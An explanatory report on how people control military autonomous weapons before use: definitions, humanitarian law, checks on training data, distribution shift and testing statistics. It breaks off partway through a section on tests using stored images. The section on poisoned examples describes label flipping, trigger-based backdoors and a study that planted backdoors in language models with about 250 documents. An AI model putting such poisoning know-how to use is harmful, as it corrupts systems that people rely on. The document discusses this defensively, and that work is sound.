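# Human control of military AI before use: data checks, testing, and limits on place and time

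## What does it mean to control a weapon before it is used?

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Such weapons are older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Harpy, an Israeli drone that could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself from the early 1990s. A recent example is the V2U, a loitering munition (a flying weapon that searches an area for a time and then dives on a target) that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find and attack targets where jamming has cut off radio control.

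Control before use means the decisions people make about a weapon before launching it, from choosing training data (the labelled examples from which a machine-learning system learns to recognise targets) to setting the limits of a mission. For the Harpy, a weapon that attacks radars, people decide in advance what kind of signal it should home on, how to test it, where to send it and for how long, but nobody picks the particular radar it hits. Real-time intervention means that a person approves, changes or stops an attack while the weapon is operating. Much of the dispute about autonomous weapons is over how far control before use can replace real-time intervention.

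### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Diplomats discussed these weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that international forums still had none. In September the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted a characterisation by consensus, but it leaves key questions open, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

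Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that the most cited definition of an autonomous weapon is American. It covers any weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find it among states, campaign groups and scholars. They also point out that it includes missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar, and even landmines, with or without AI. In 2017, Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much narrower definition. It reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", so it could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

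The broad definition is more useful for thinking about control, because the difficulty of control does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) treat this as the core problem in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which they wrote for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Even a weapon that follows a fixed rule ("if x happens, do y") can have effects that its user did not foresee, because those effects depend on what is around the target at that moment.

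A remotely piloted drone does not raise this difficulty, because its pilot may be very far away but still sees the target through a video link and chooses to fire at it. Nor does AI that only advises people, such as software that sifts sensor data and proposes targets. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says such a system is not autonomous as such if a person then decides whether to attack. But Boulanin and colleagues warn that if the person merely rubber-stamps the machine's proposals, the result is in effect an autonomous weapon that only appears to be remote-controlled. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

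Specialists describe a person's role during an attack as in, on or out of a "loop" of decisions. A person in the loop must approve each attack before the weapon fires. A person on the loop watches the weapon select and attack targets and can stop it. A person out of the loop does neither, so only earlier decisions constrain the weapon. A weapon's engineering does not settle which role applies, because a change of orders could move the same weapon from one category to another. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to Just Security.

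### What the law asks of the person in control

Every attack must satisfy three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Under one of them, distinction, attackers may direct force only against combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

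The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a military objective if the attacker should expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so someone has to weigh one against the other.

The rule of precautions requires those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate.

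All these duties fall on people, not on the weapon. They apply to attacks, so it matters when an attack begins, and lawyers disagree about that. One view is that it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues argue that it begins when the weapon is activated, because from then on anything in the area that fits its target profile (the sensor readings it treats as a target) is in direct danger, even if the sensors have not yet found it. On this view, the person who launches the weapon bears a heavy burden, because their judgement has to cover everything it might encounter until it stops. The first view is awkward too, because an attack by an unsupervised weapon would begin when no person is deciding anything.

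"Human control" is the usual term for what people must retain, although governments have also used "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, more recently in the GGE, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Boulanin and colleagues reduce it to two requirements. The user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the specific environment, and must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), which draws on the experience of 49 specialists, gives a three-part definition: a person should be able to foresee what the system will do, decide on suitable action in time, and act in a way that can affect its use. Someone who launches a weapon that cannot be recalled can meet the last condition only before launch, by narrowing the mission or refusing to launch.

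### Who decides what, and when

Many people work on a weapon before it reaches that person. In the design stage, a defence ministry states what it wants, and engineers turn the request into sensors, a warhead, software and a way to switch the weapon off. Their design also determines what a later user can restrict. A commander cannot put a time limit on a munition that has no timer. If the weapon recognises targets by machine learning, developers choose and label the training data. Those choices determine what the weapon will treat as a target, often in finer detail than any written requirement.

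Testers then check whether the system meets its specification (verification) and whether it does what is needed in its real setting (validation). The U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans for major programmes. Lawyers review whether the state could use the weapon lawfully, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of the protocol's parties. Defence officials decide whether to buy it, and the service that receives it trains crews and writes the tactics.

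Mission planning is the first stage that concerns one weapon on one day rather than a type of weapon. A commander and staff set the objective, the target profile and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). Someone then authorises the launch, and an operator activates the weapon. During the attack, the software compares sensor readings with the target profile, and the weapon strikes if they match. A person takes part at that point only if the designers built in a way to do so and the commander has assigned someone to the task. Afterwards, officers assess the effects, and the weapon may go back to its designers or testers depending on what the officers learn. The AutoPractices Project models this life cycle in nine stages, which need not occur in order.

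Boulanin and colleagues object to giving all these stages equal weight because they think early measures cannot replace measures at the point of use that let people judge a particular attack. The ICRC had already told the GGE that control in design alone would not be enough, because real battlefields vary too much. Both points are strong objections to relying on decisions that engineers made years earlier, but weaker objections to a limit that a commander sets an hour before launch using that morning's intelligence, though even this limit rests on a forecast.

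Limits on place and time are often set late, by the people planning or running an operation. In Boulanin and colleagues' scheme, designers make it possible to restrict where and for how long a weapon operates, and mission planners choose the actual limits. U.S. Department of Defense policy also ties the limits to the people running the operation. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon cannot do so, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator.

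"Before use" is more exact than "before deployment" because an army may deploy a munition to its units years before anyone decides where a particular round will search. "Before deployment" would leave out the last and best-informed decisions before launch. Use starts at activation, and an operator can say when that happens.

### Three kinds of limit

Boulanin and colleagues sort the available measures into limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings, and human–machine interaction. Puscas, writing for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, uses the same division and notes that the GGE chair had also listed it.

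Limits on the weapon cover what it may attack, where, for how long and with what effect. A target profile can use heat, weight, speed, electromagnetic signature or an image, and the narrower the profile, the fewer civilian objects will match it. Planners can add a geofence (a boundary in software outside which the weapon must not attack) and a list of places it must not strike, such as hospitals. They can also limit the number and type of munitions. A fail-safe can make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or goes outside its limits.

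Limits on the surroundings keep the wrong people and objects away from the weapon. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and turn civilian ships back, and soldiers on land can put up barriers and warning signs. Armed forces already take such steps around sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and autonomous air defences. In a town, they may have no practical way to keep people away.

Human–machine interaction covers whatever lets a person monitor the weapon and intervene, including a data link, a display, a way to veto an attack or shut the weapon down, and training in how to use them. The person also needs time to act, because a supervisor who learns of an attack as it happens can do little about it.

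Planners can fix a geofence completely before launch, but some other limits also depend on people while the weapon is in use. If soldiers close off a valley beforehand, somebody has to keep it closed while the weapon is searching. An abort command is designed years before anyone needs it, but it works only if someone is watching and the link holds. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that most foreseeable situations call for all three kinds of limit together. They allow a narrow exception for weapons that attack objects and not people. Supervision of these weapons might be unnecessary if the limits on the weapon and its surroundings make the user certain enough that protected persons and objects are not at risk.

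### A munition, a box and two hours

A hypothetical case close to that exception shows how much people decide in advance. A commander sends a loitering munition to spend two hours searching a 10 km by 10 km area for armoured vehicles. The munition has a camera and software trained on labelled images to recognise such vehicles. Once it is in the air, nobody approves the target or supervises the attack.

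Under the American definitions, this is probably an autonomous weapon rather than a "semi-autonomous" one. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The official examples of a target group are narrow, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and Just Security suggests that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad to qualify.

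When the munition leaves its launcher, people have already decided the following:

- A ministry wanted a munition that could find its own targets, and engineers chose its camera, its warhead and the ways in which it can fail safely.
- Developers chose which vehicles to show the software as armoured, from which angles and in what weather, and which tractors, buses and lorries to show it as things to leave alone.
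- Developers also set how close a match must be before the software treats an object as a target. A looser setting misses fewer tanks and hits more tractors.
- Testers picked the terrain, the decoys and the number of trials, and officials accepted the error rate that came out.
- Lawyers found that the state could use the munition lawfully, perhaps only under certain conditions.
- Officials bought it, and the army taught its crews what it can and cannot do.
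- The commander's staff drew the box, chose the two hours, marked the places inside the box that are off limits, and specified what the munition should do if it finds nothing.
- The commander judged, from what was known about civilians in those 100 square kilometres, that the expected harm would not be excessive, and gave the order.

Nobody has decided which vehicle the munition will hit, or exactly where or when. The commander may not know whether the box contains an armoured vehicle. Over two hours, a crew may surrender, or a family may stop beside a parked column. Are the decisions people made before launch enough to govern an attack that happens an hour and fifty minutes later?

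## What can checks on training data establish?

The developers' choice of training images is the earliest decision that affects which vehicle the munition hits. A target recogniser begins as a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers give it images in which people have drawn a box around each object and named it. The function outputs its own boxes and names, each with a score between 0 and 1. A training program compares these with the people's labels and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the function reproduces the labels well and usually works on new images that resemble the training images. In flight, the munition treats an object as a target if the object's score for "armoured vehicle" is above a threshold the developers chose. Recognisers that use radar or infrared signals can learn the same way.

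A recogniser learns to use any feature that predicts the label in its training data, even one unrelated to the object. If every tank in the images stands among trees, it can learn to identify tanks by the trees. In a much-repeated story, a tank recogniser made this mistake, but *Incident 29*, a database entry on the case, describes the story as potentially apocryphal. The early failures of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, are better documented. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, recounts that the project's algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia and, a year later, rocks as buildings in Afghanistan. An engineer could read all of a recogniser's code without finding such a fault, because the same code can train a good recogniser or a bad one, depending on the data.

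### Origin and custody

The simplest check is to establish where each image came from and who has handled it since. The unit that collects an image logs the sensor, place and date, and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Whoever receives the file later can recompute the code and compare the two. This check catches altered files and footage that nobody can trace. The log also shows how old the images are and whether they come from a sensor like the weapon's.

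Armed forces often find they have little data to check. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that Maven's staff got access to several years of stored video but could not integrate it with current systems. A team that later tried to build a submarine-hunting algorithm found that P-8 patrol planes wiped their hard drives at the end of each mission.

Ukraine has far more footage than anyone could label. In March 2026 it opened an online portal with more than two million hours of combat drone video, as Ritters (2026) reported in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, and it adds over five terabytes a day. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the dataset on its Avengers Labs platform has 5 million annotated frames, most of them from its DELTA combat system. At 25 frames a second, two million hours of video is 180 billion frames,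 or 36,000 for every annotated one.

Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers Labs' battlefield data in August 2026, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions". *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that a separate collection of more than 500,000 hours of drone footage is open to NATO and Ukrainian users. Russia's defence ministry has announced its own combat-data platform, which more than 40 organisations have joined, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), published by the state outlet Sputnik.

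*Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the ministry screens companies for ties to Russia and for sanctions, and that up to 12 British firms will train their models without the data leaving Ukraine's protected system. These custody controls make theft and tampering harder. But partners train without direct access to sensitive information, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, so a foreign firm depends on Ukraine's own checks.

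Even perfect custody proves only that a file is what the camera recorded. Somebody still has to decide what the object was, and the enemy has some influence over what the cameras film. If Russian soldiers put out a plywood tank and a drone films it, the log and the hash will both be in order even though the tank is fake.

### Labels

To check that decision, a supervisor has two people label the same images separately and measures how often they agree. The raw percentage is flattering when targets are rare. Suppose two annotators go through 1,000 objects, and each calls 100 of them armoured vehicles. They agree on 80 armoured vehicles and on 880 other objects, so they agree 96% of the time. But two people who handed out 100 "armoured" labels each at random would be expected to agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement above chance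 by the most that the annotators could have achieved above chance:

κ = (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.78

The disputed objects give a plainer picture. At least one annotator called 120 objects armoured vehicles, and the two disagreed about 40 of them.

Low agreement between labellers exposes vague instructions, careless work and categories that people cannot tell apart in a grainy image. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who labelled images inconsistently. Some became frustrated and wrote expletives on the images. Maven then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. Manson told The Wire China that labelling problems persist, and that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract out for labelling alone.

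Measuring agreement between annotators cannot reveal a mistake that both of them make. If both label a tractor under a tarpaulin as a self-propelled gun, kappa, the measure of their agreement, goes up. A supervisor can catch this mistake only with evidence from outside the image, such as a photograph from the ground or a reading from another sensor.

Labels also describe what an object looks like, whereas the law of distinction depends on what it is doing. A tank whose crew is fighting looks much like a tank whose crew has just decided to surrender. Adding categories may help with some of this. Maven's algorithms in Ukraine could not tell working tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, and developers can try to fix that by labelling wrecks separately. Surrender is harder to label because the sign may be brief or outside the frame. Annotators cannot label whether destroying a vehicle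 would bring a definite military advantage at that moment, because the image does not show it.

### Coverage

A dataset with a perfect history and perfect labels can still lack examples of conditions that the weapon may meet, such as snow. To check coverage, developers list these conditions, count the labelled examples of each combination, and look for combinations with none. The list below is an invented example for the munition in the 10 km by 10 km box.

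| Condition | Values | Number | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicle | 20 types | 20 | 20 |
| Terrain | field, forest edge, road, village, town | 5 | 100 |
| Weather and ground | dry, rain, fog, mud, dust, snow | 6 | 600 |
| Light | full day, low sun, dusk, night | 4 | 2,400 |
| Camera angle | five steps from level to straight down | 5 | 12,000 |
| Distance | near, middle, far | 3 | 36,000 |
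| State of the vehicle | in the open, under netting, half hidden, wrecked | 4 | 144,000 |
| Civilian look-alikes | the same again for 20 kinds of tractor, bus and lorry | ×2 | 288,000 |

Training one Maven algorithm might take 10,000 images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. That many images would leave at least 278,000 of these cells empty. Ukraine's 5 million frames would average about 17 per cell, but battlefield footage is never spread evenly, because drones film where the fighting is and when the weather is good enough to fly.

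The table overstates the difficulty somewhat, because a recogniser does not need an example of every combination. One that has learned from a T-72 in snow and a T-90 in mud may well recognise a T-90 in snow. But nobody can tell from a count which missing combinations it will handle, so the count is mainly useful for showing testers where the recogniser might fail. A commander can reduce the number of combinations by being specific about place and time. If the box contains two kinds of terrain, and the forecast gives one kind of weather and one kind of light for the two hours, the number falls from 288,000 to 4,800.

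Civilian look-alikes deserve more attention than they usually get. A developer who wants a munition to find tanks has more reason to collect images of tanks than of combine harvesters. Ukraine's ministry lists tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets in its dataset. Civilian vehicles may well appear in the same frames, but the published list does not include them, and a buyer should ask how many there are and whether anyone labelled them. The ministry says that models trained on the data already support missions in which an unmanned system enters a designated area, finds a target on its own and acts on it, which is very close to what the invented munition does.

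Developers can fill some cells with synthetic data, meaning images they generate from real ones. This helps because Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians are. A developer can render a known tank in snow, at dusk, from above. However, the rendering includes only the variations that somebody thought of, and a recogniser may rely on quirks of the rendering. Checking for this requires testing the recogniser on real images of the same conditions, but those may be the images that nobody has.

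### What happens when conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. The Modern War Institute (2026), at West Point, states that machine-learning algorithms identify patterns reliably only in surroundings consistent with their training. The public evidence for weapons supports this, though most of it is officials' remarks and journalists' reporting, with little detail about test methods.

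In 2021, the US Air Force tested an experimental target recogniser that had performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, though its confidence was 90%, according to Major General Daniel Simpson. He blamed the training data. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports his remarks but gives neither the number of images nor a test protocol. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, nobody can tell from this account which change caused the errors.

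The gap between 25% and 90% matters more than the low accuracy itself. A recogniser's score depends on the categories it learned, so it can be high for an object unlike anything in the training data if the object falls on the "missile" side of the boundary between categories. A commander who raises the munition's score threshold removes doubtful detections, but not mistakes that score 0.95.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. In 2024 Bloomberg reported tests in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were right 84% of the time. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that reporting, notes that the training data was skewed towards desert scenes and that Maven's success rate dropped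 elsewhere. The rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. These accounts do not say how many images the testers used or how often Maven detected objects that were not there. The human figure also calls for some caution, because Manson says Maven's staff struggled to establish a human baseline at all.

Manson has since reported that models' success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, and the algorithms could not recognise tanks, or objects in snow. Maven's staff then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain the algorithms. Scores slowly began to recover. The team kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for Ukraine.

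Retraining did not remove the false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, one pass over the munition's 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections. This is only an illustration, because Maven looks for many kinds of object, mostly from much farther away, and a munition might use a stricter threshold. But the munition in the example has no analyst to discard false detections, as Maven does.

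Later evidence is patchy. By November 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's models were detecting objects nearly five times faster than before, according to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy. The US military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and has shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson adds that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, and that a drop of sea spray can spoil the tracking on a boat with one camera. Ukraine's ministry says its system detects 70% of enemy targets in real time, by day and night. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in a Military Times article carried by Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half, because the targets are camouflaged. Neither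 figure measures false detections, and none of these later reports gives a new comparison with human analysts.

Recognisers can also do better than people on footage that suits them. Shortly before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When Maven's staff ran the same video through the software, it found the shepherd in less than a second. The evidence therefore suggests that these systems' performance in one place is a poor guide to their performance in another.

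Enemies can also cause a shift on purpose. US Marines got past an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box and pretending to be trees, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. In the article, the analyst Paul Scharre explained that a system trained on people walking can miss a person doing somersaults. Even if a coverage table had a row for somersaults, an enemy could try something else that the table didn't include.

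### Keeping test images apart

Developers hold back some labelled images to measure how well the recogniser has learned. If a test image is also in the training set, the recogniser may have memorised it, and the score will be too high. Exact copies are easy to remove, but drone video is more of a problem because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If a developer sets aside a random tenth of the frames for testing, nearly every test frame will have a near-copy in the training set.

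The remedy is to divide the data by flight, place or date, and to keep all the images from each flight in either the training set or the test set. It also helps to give the test images to people who are not building the system. Developers who see the test score after every change will keep the changes that raise it, and after enough rounds will have fitted the recogniser to the test.

Keeping test data separate from training data does not help if both lack the same conditions. An algorithm trained on desert flights can do well on other desert flights and still fail badly in the Philippines. A harder test would leave an entire condition out of training. For example, developers could train the recogniser on images without snow and then test it on images with snow, which would give a rough idea of how it handles something new.

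Because Ukraine shares its data widely, different models are more likely to have the same gaps. More than 100 Ukrainian companies already train models on the government's Brave1 Dataroom, according to the defence ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. If their customers also test on Ukrainian footage, many different drones could pass with the same blind spot. MIT Technology Review's *戦場映像がAI訓練に、ウクライナ戦争が生んだ「新たな金脈」* reports that no authority regulates the market in this data yet.

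### Poisoned examples

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the system learns a fault the attacker wants. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* describes two common techniques. An attacker can flip labels, for instance by marking tanks as lorries, or plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A recogniser with a backdoor might identify tanks correctly unless they carry a particular painted pattern. A worse backdoor would make it identify a bus with that pattern as a tank. The article also argues that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' systems, so armies have reason to expect others to try it on them.

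Defenders can compare each label with the labels of similar images and look for odd clusters. They can also retrain without a suspect source and see what changes, or search the finished model for small patterns that flip its answers. These checks often catch crude label flipping but may miss a few well-made backdoor examples, and the best-known recent study suggests that a few can be enough to plant a backdoor.

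*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. This included the largest models, which had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

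Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make bigger datasets safer. The number also mattered far more than the share when they further trained an existing model on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. Additional clean training slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

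The figure of 250 does not carry over to target recognition. Producing gibberish is a simple fault, and the researchers leave open whether more complex faults need more examples. Image recognisers are usually much smaller than the language models studied and train on the same images many times, so the number could be higher or lower. An attacker also needs an insider, a compromised labelling contractor or a scene staged for the enemy's drones to tamper with a military dataset, whereas anyone can put text on the public web, where language models get much of their data.

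The warning against relying on a dataset's size for protection probably does carry over. If, for illustration, 250 of Ukraine's 5 million frames were poisoned, that would be one in 20,000. An inspector who checked 10,000 frames at random would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one poisoned frame, and would need to check about 60,000 for a 95% chance. The inspector would also have to recognise that a smudge on a turret was deliberate. A search can find poisoned frames, but finding none is weak evidence that there are none, and ordinary testing will not help unless the testers happen to include the trigger.

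### Records, and models with no records to read

This work is of little use to a commander who never hears about it. Developers can record the sources and dates of the images, the instructions to annotators and how well they agreed, the number of images for each condition, the division into training and test data, the searches for poisoned data, and every later change. The most valuable entry is the list of known gaps. If the munition's record shows that it was trained without images of snow, and snow falls the night before the mission, the commander's staff have a reason to cancel. After a wrongful engagement (an attack by the weapon on a person or object it was not meant to attack), investigators can also use the record to see whether the fault came from the data.

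Records go out of date, so someone has to keep checking them against current conditions. On 28 February 2026, an American missile struck a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people. Air Force Times reported that people briefed on the preliminary findings had told CNN that US Central Command drew up the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. The fault was in target data, but failing to check how old the data is would be just as dangerous with training data.

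The buyer often has no such records. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, question whether the Pentagon itself can get the data it needs to examine the proprietary systems it buys. In July 2025 the Pentagon engaged OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to prototype software agents based on their general-purpose models. One team in a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm contest plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into instructions for the drones. A mistake in translating "north of the road" could send a swarm to the wrong village, even though the model does not pick out tanks in a picture.

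A buyer who cannot inspect a model's training data cannot check who has handled the data, whether its labels are correct or what situations it covers, and cannot rule out that it included the test questions. The buyer can require a written description of the data in the contract, test the model from the outside and train it further on their own data. They cannot rely on further training to remove backdoors planted by poisoned data, because Souly and colleagues did not establish whether backdoors survive the training that companies give a model before release. Governments face a similar problem in checking each other's weapons, because they do not want to share their datasets.

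### Equipment that nobody has photographed

An objection to all these checks is that they cover only data already collected. However carefully an army inspects its images of today's enemy vehicles, it will have none of the vehicle the enemy introduces next year.

The objection is right, but how much it matters depends on how the weapon fails. If the munition meets a new kind of tank and flies on, the commander has lost a target and no civilian is worse off. It would be reasonable to accept that risk if recognisers reliably ignored unfamiliar objects, but the Air Force's experiment shows that they may not. Developers can add a test for unfamiliar objects and have the munition ignore anything the test flags, though the test will sometimes mistake unfamiliar objects for familiar ones, or the reverse.

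New kinds of civilian objects are a greater legal concern. A farmer near the front may weld an anti-drone cage onto a tractor, which will then look from above rather like the armoured vehicles that carry the same cages. Data collectors pay some attention to civilian objects, and the submarine-hunting team gathered images of buoys and dhows as well as destroyers. But one defence official described the main effort to Manson as watching the Chinese armed forces "all the time" to get training data, and tractors are unlikely to be watched as closely.

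Synthetic images can help once intelligence services have a photograph or drawing of the new vehicle. After the vehicle appears, developers have to collect and label real images, retrain the recogniser and check it again. A US Army division said it spent a week training models to recognise tanks for an experiment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*. A week is very fast for military procurement, but the munition may be needed sooner in the opening days of a war.

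## How much can testing prove?

Developers test a retrained recogniser by putting an object in front of it, or in front of the whole munition, and recording the result. This is the most direct evidence available before launch, whereas checks on training data suggest where the recogniser may go wrong. But *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) repeats a maxim of the field, that testing can show that a system has faults but not that it has none. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), nobody can test every input to an autonomous system, or even know what percentage of its possible outputs the tests have covered.

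Two failure rates matter for the munition in the 10 km by 10 km box: how often it fails to hit an armoured vehicle, and how often it attacks a civilian vehicle, which is a wrongful engagement. A good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other. For example, a munition that hits every tank on a test range containing only tanks might also hit every tractor it encounters in use.

### What a clean record proves

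Suppose testers fly the munition, without its warhead, past 300 civilian vehicles, and it attacks none of them. If p is the true chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle in one encounter, the chance of no attacks in 300 encounters is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p were 1%, that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So either the true rate is below about 1%, or the testers got a result that had less than a one-in-twenty chance of happening.

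For any number of trials n, testers can work out the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a munition makes no mistakes in a series of test encounters, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of encounters. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Because it gives an upper bound rather than an estimate, testers who see no mistakes in 300 encounters cannot tell whether the true rate is zero or 0.9%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake, and more if the munition makes any.

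| Wrongful engagements in the trials | 95% upper bound | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1% | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |

The rule assumes the encounters are independent. If testers fly past the same 30 vehicles ten times each, the later passes add little information, because a recogniser that did not flag a red tractor once will probably not flag it again. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passes per vehicle and ρ is how closely results for the same vehicle agree, from 0 to 1. With ten passes and ρ at 0.5, the 300 encounters count as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

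### Ten tanks and a thousand civilian vehicles

Suppose a munition's recogniser finds 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. Whether that 1% is low enough depends on how many civilian vehicles the munition scans. Suppose its search area contains 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, and it scans each once.

- Tanks it nominates as targets: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Civilian vehicles it nominates as targets: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

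The recogniser classifies 99% of the vehicles correctly, but about half of those it nominates as targets are civilian. If the munition, which can attack only once, meets the vehicles in random order and dives on the first one it nominates, it has about a one-in-two chance of destroying a civilian vehicle. A record of 300 encounters without an error barely rules this case out, since it is compatible with an error rate just under 1%.

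Developers can make the recogniser stricter by raising its threshold. If it then found 80% of tanks and mistook only 0.1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, it would nominate eight tanks and one civilian vehicle from a group of 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. A commander might instead want it to keep finding 95% of the tanks, with no more than one nomination in 100 being civilian. The recogniser could then mistake only about one civilian vehicle in 10,400 for a tank. To show this, testers would need about 31,000 encounters with civilian vehicles without a single mistake.

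The share of a munition's attacks that are correct depends as much on the place as on the recogniser. On a stretch of front with 10 tanks and only 10 civilian vehicles, the original recogniser would on average nominate 95 tanks for every civilian vehicle. Testers can therefore measure a munition's error rates but cannot certify what share of its attacks will be correct. The commander's staff have to supply an estimate of the traffic.

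### Tests on stored images

Running thirty-one thousand encounters is practical only on a computer, where developers begin by testing the recogniser on labelled images they kept out of training. This component test takes minutes, can be repeated exactly and can include thousands of tractors. It is good for comparing two versions of a recogniser and for finding the vehicles it confuses.

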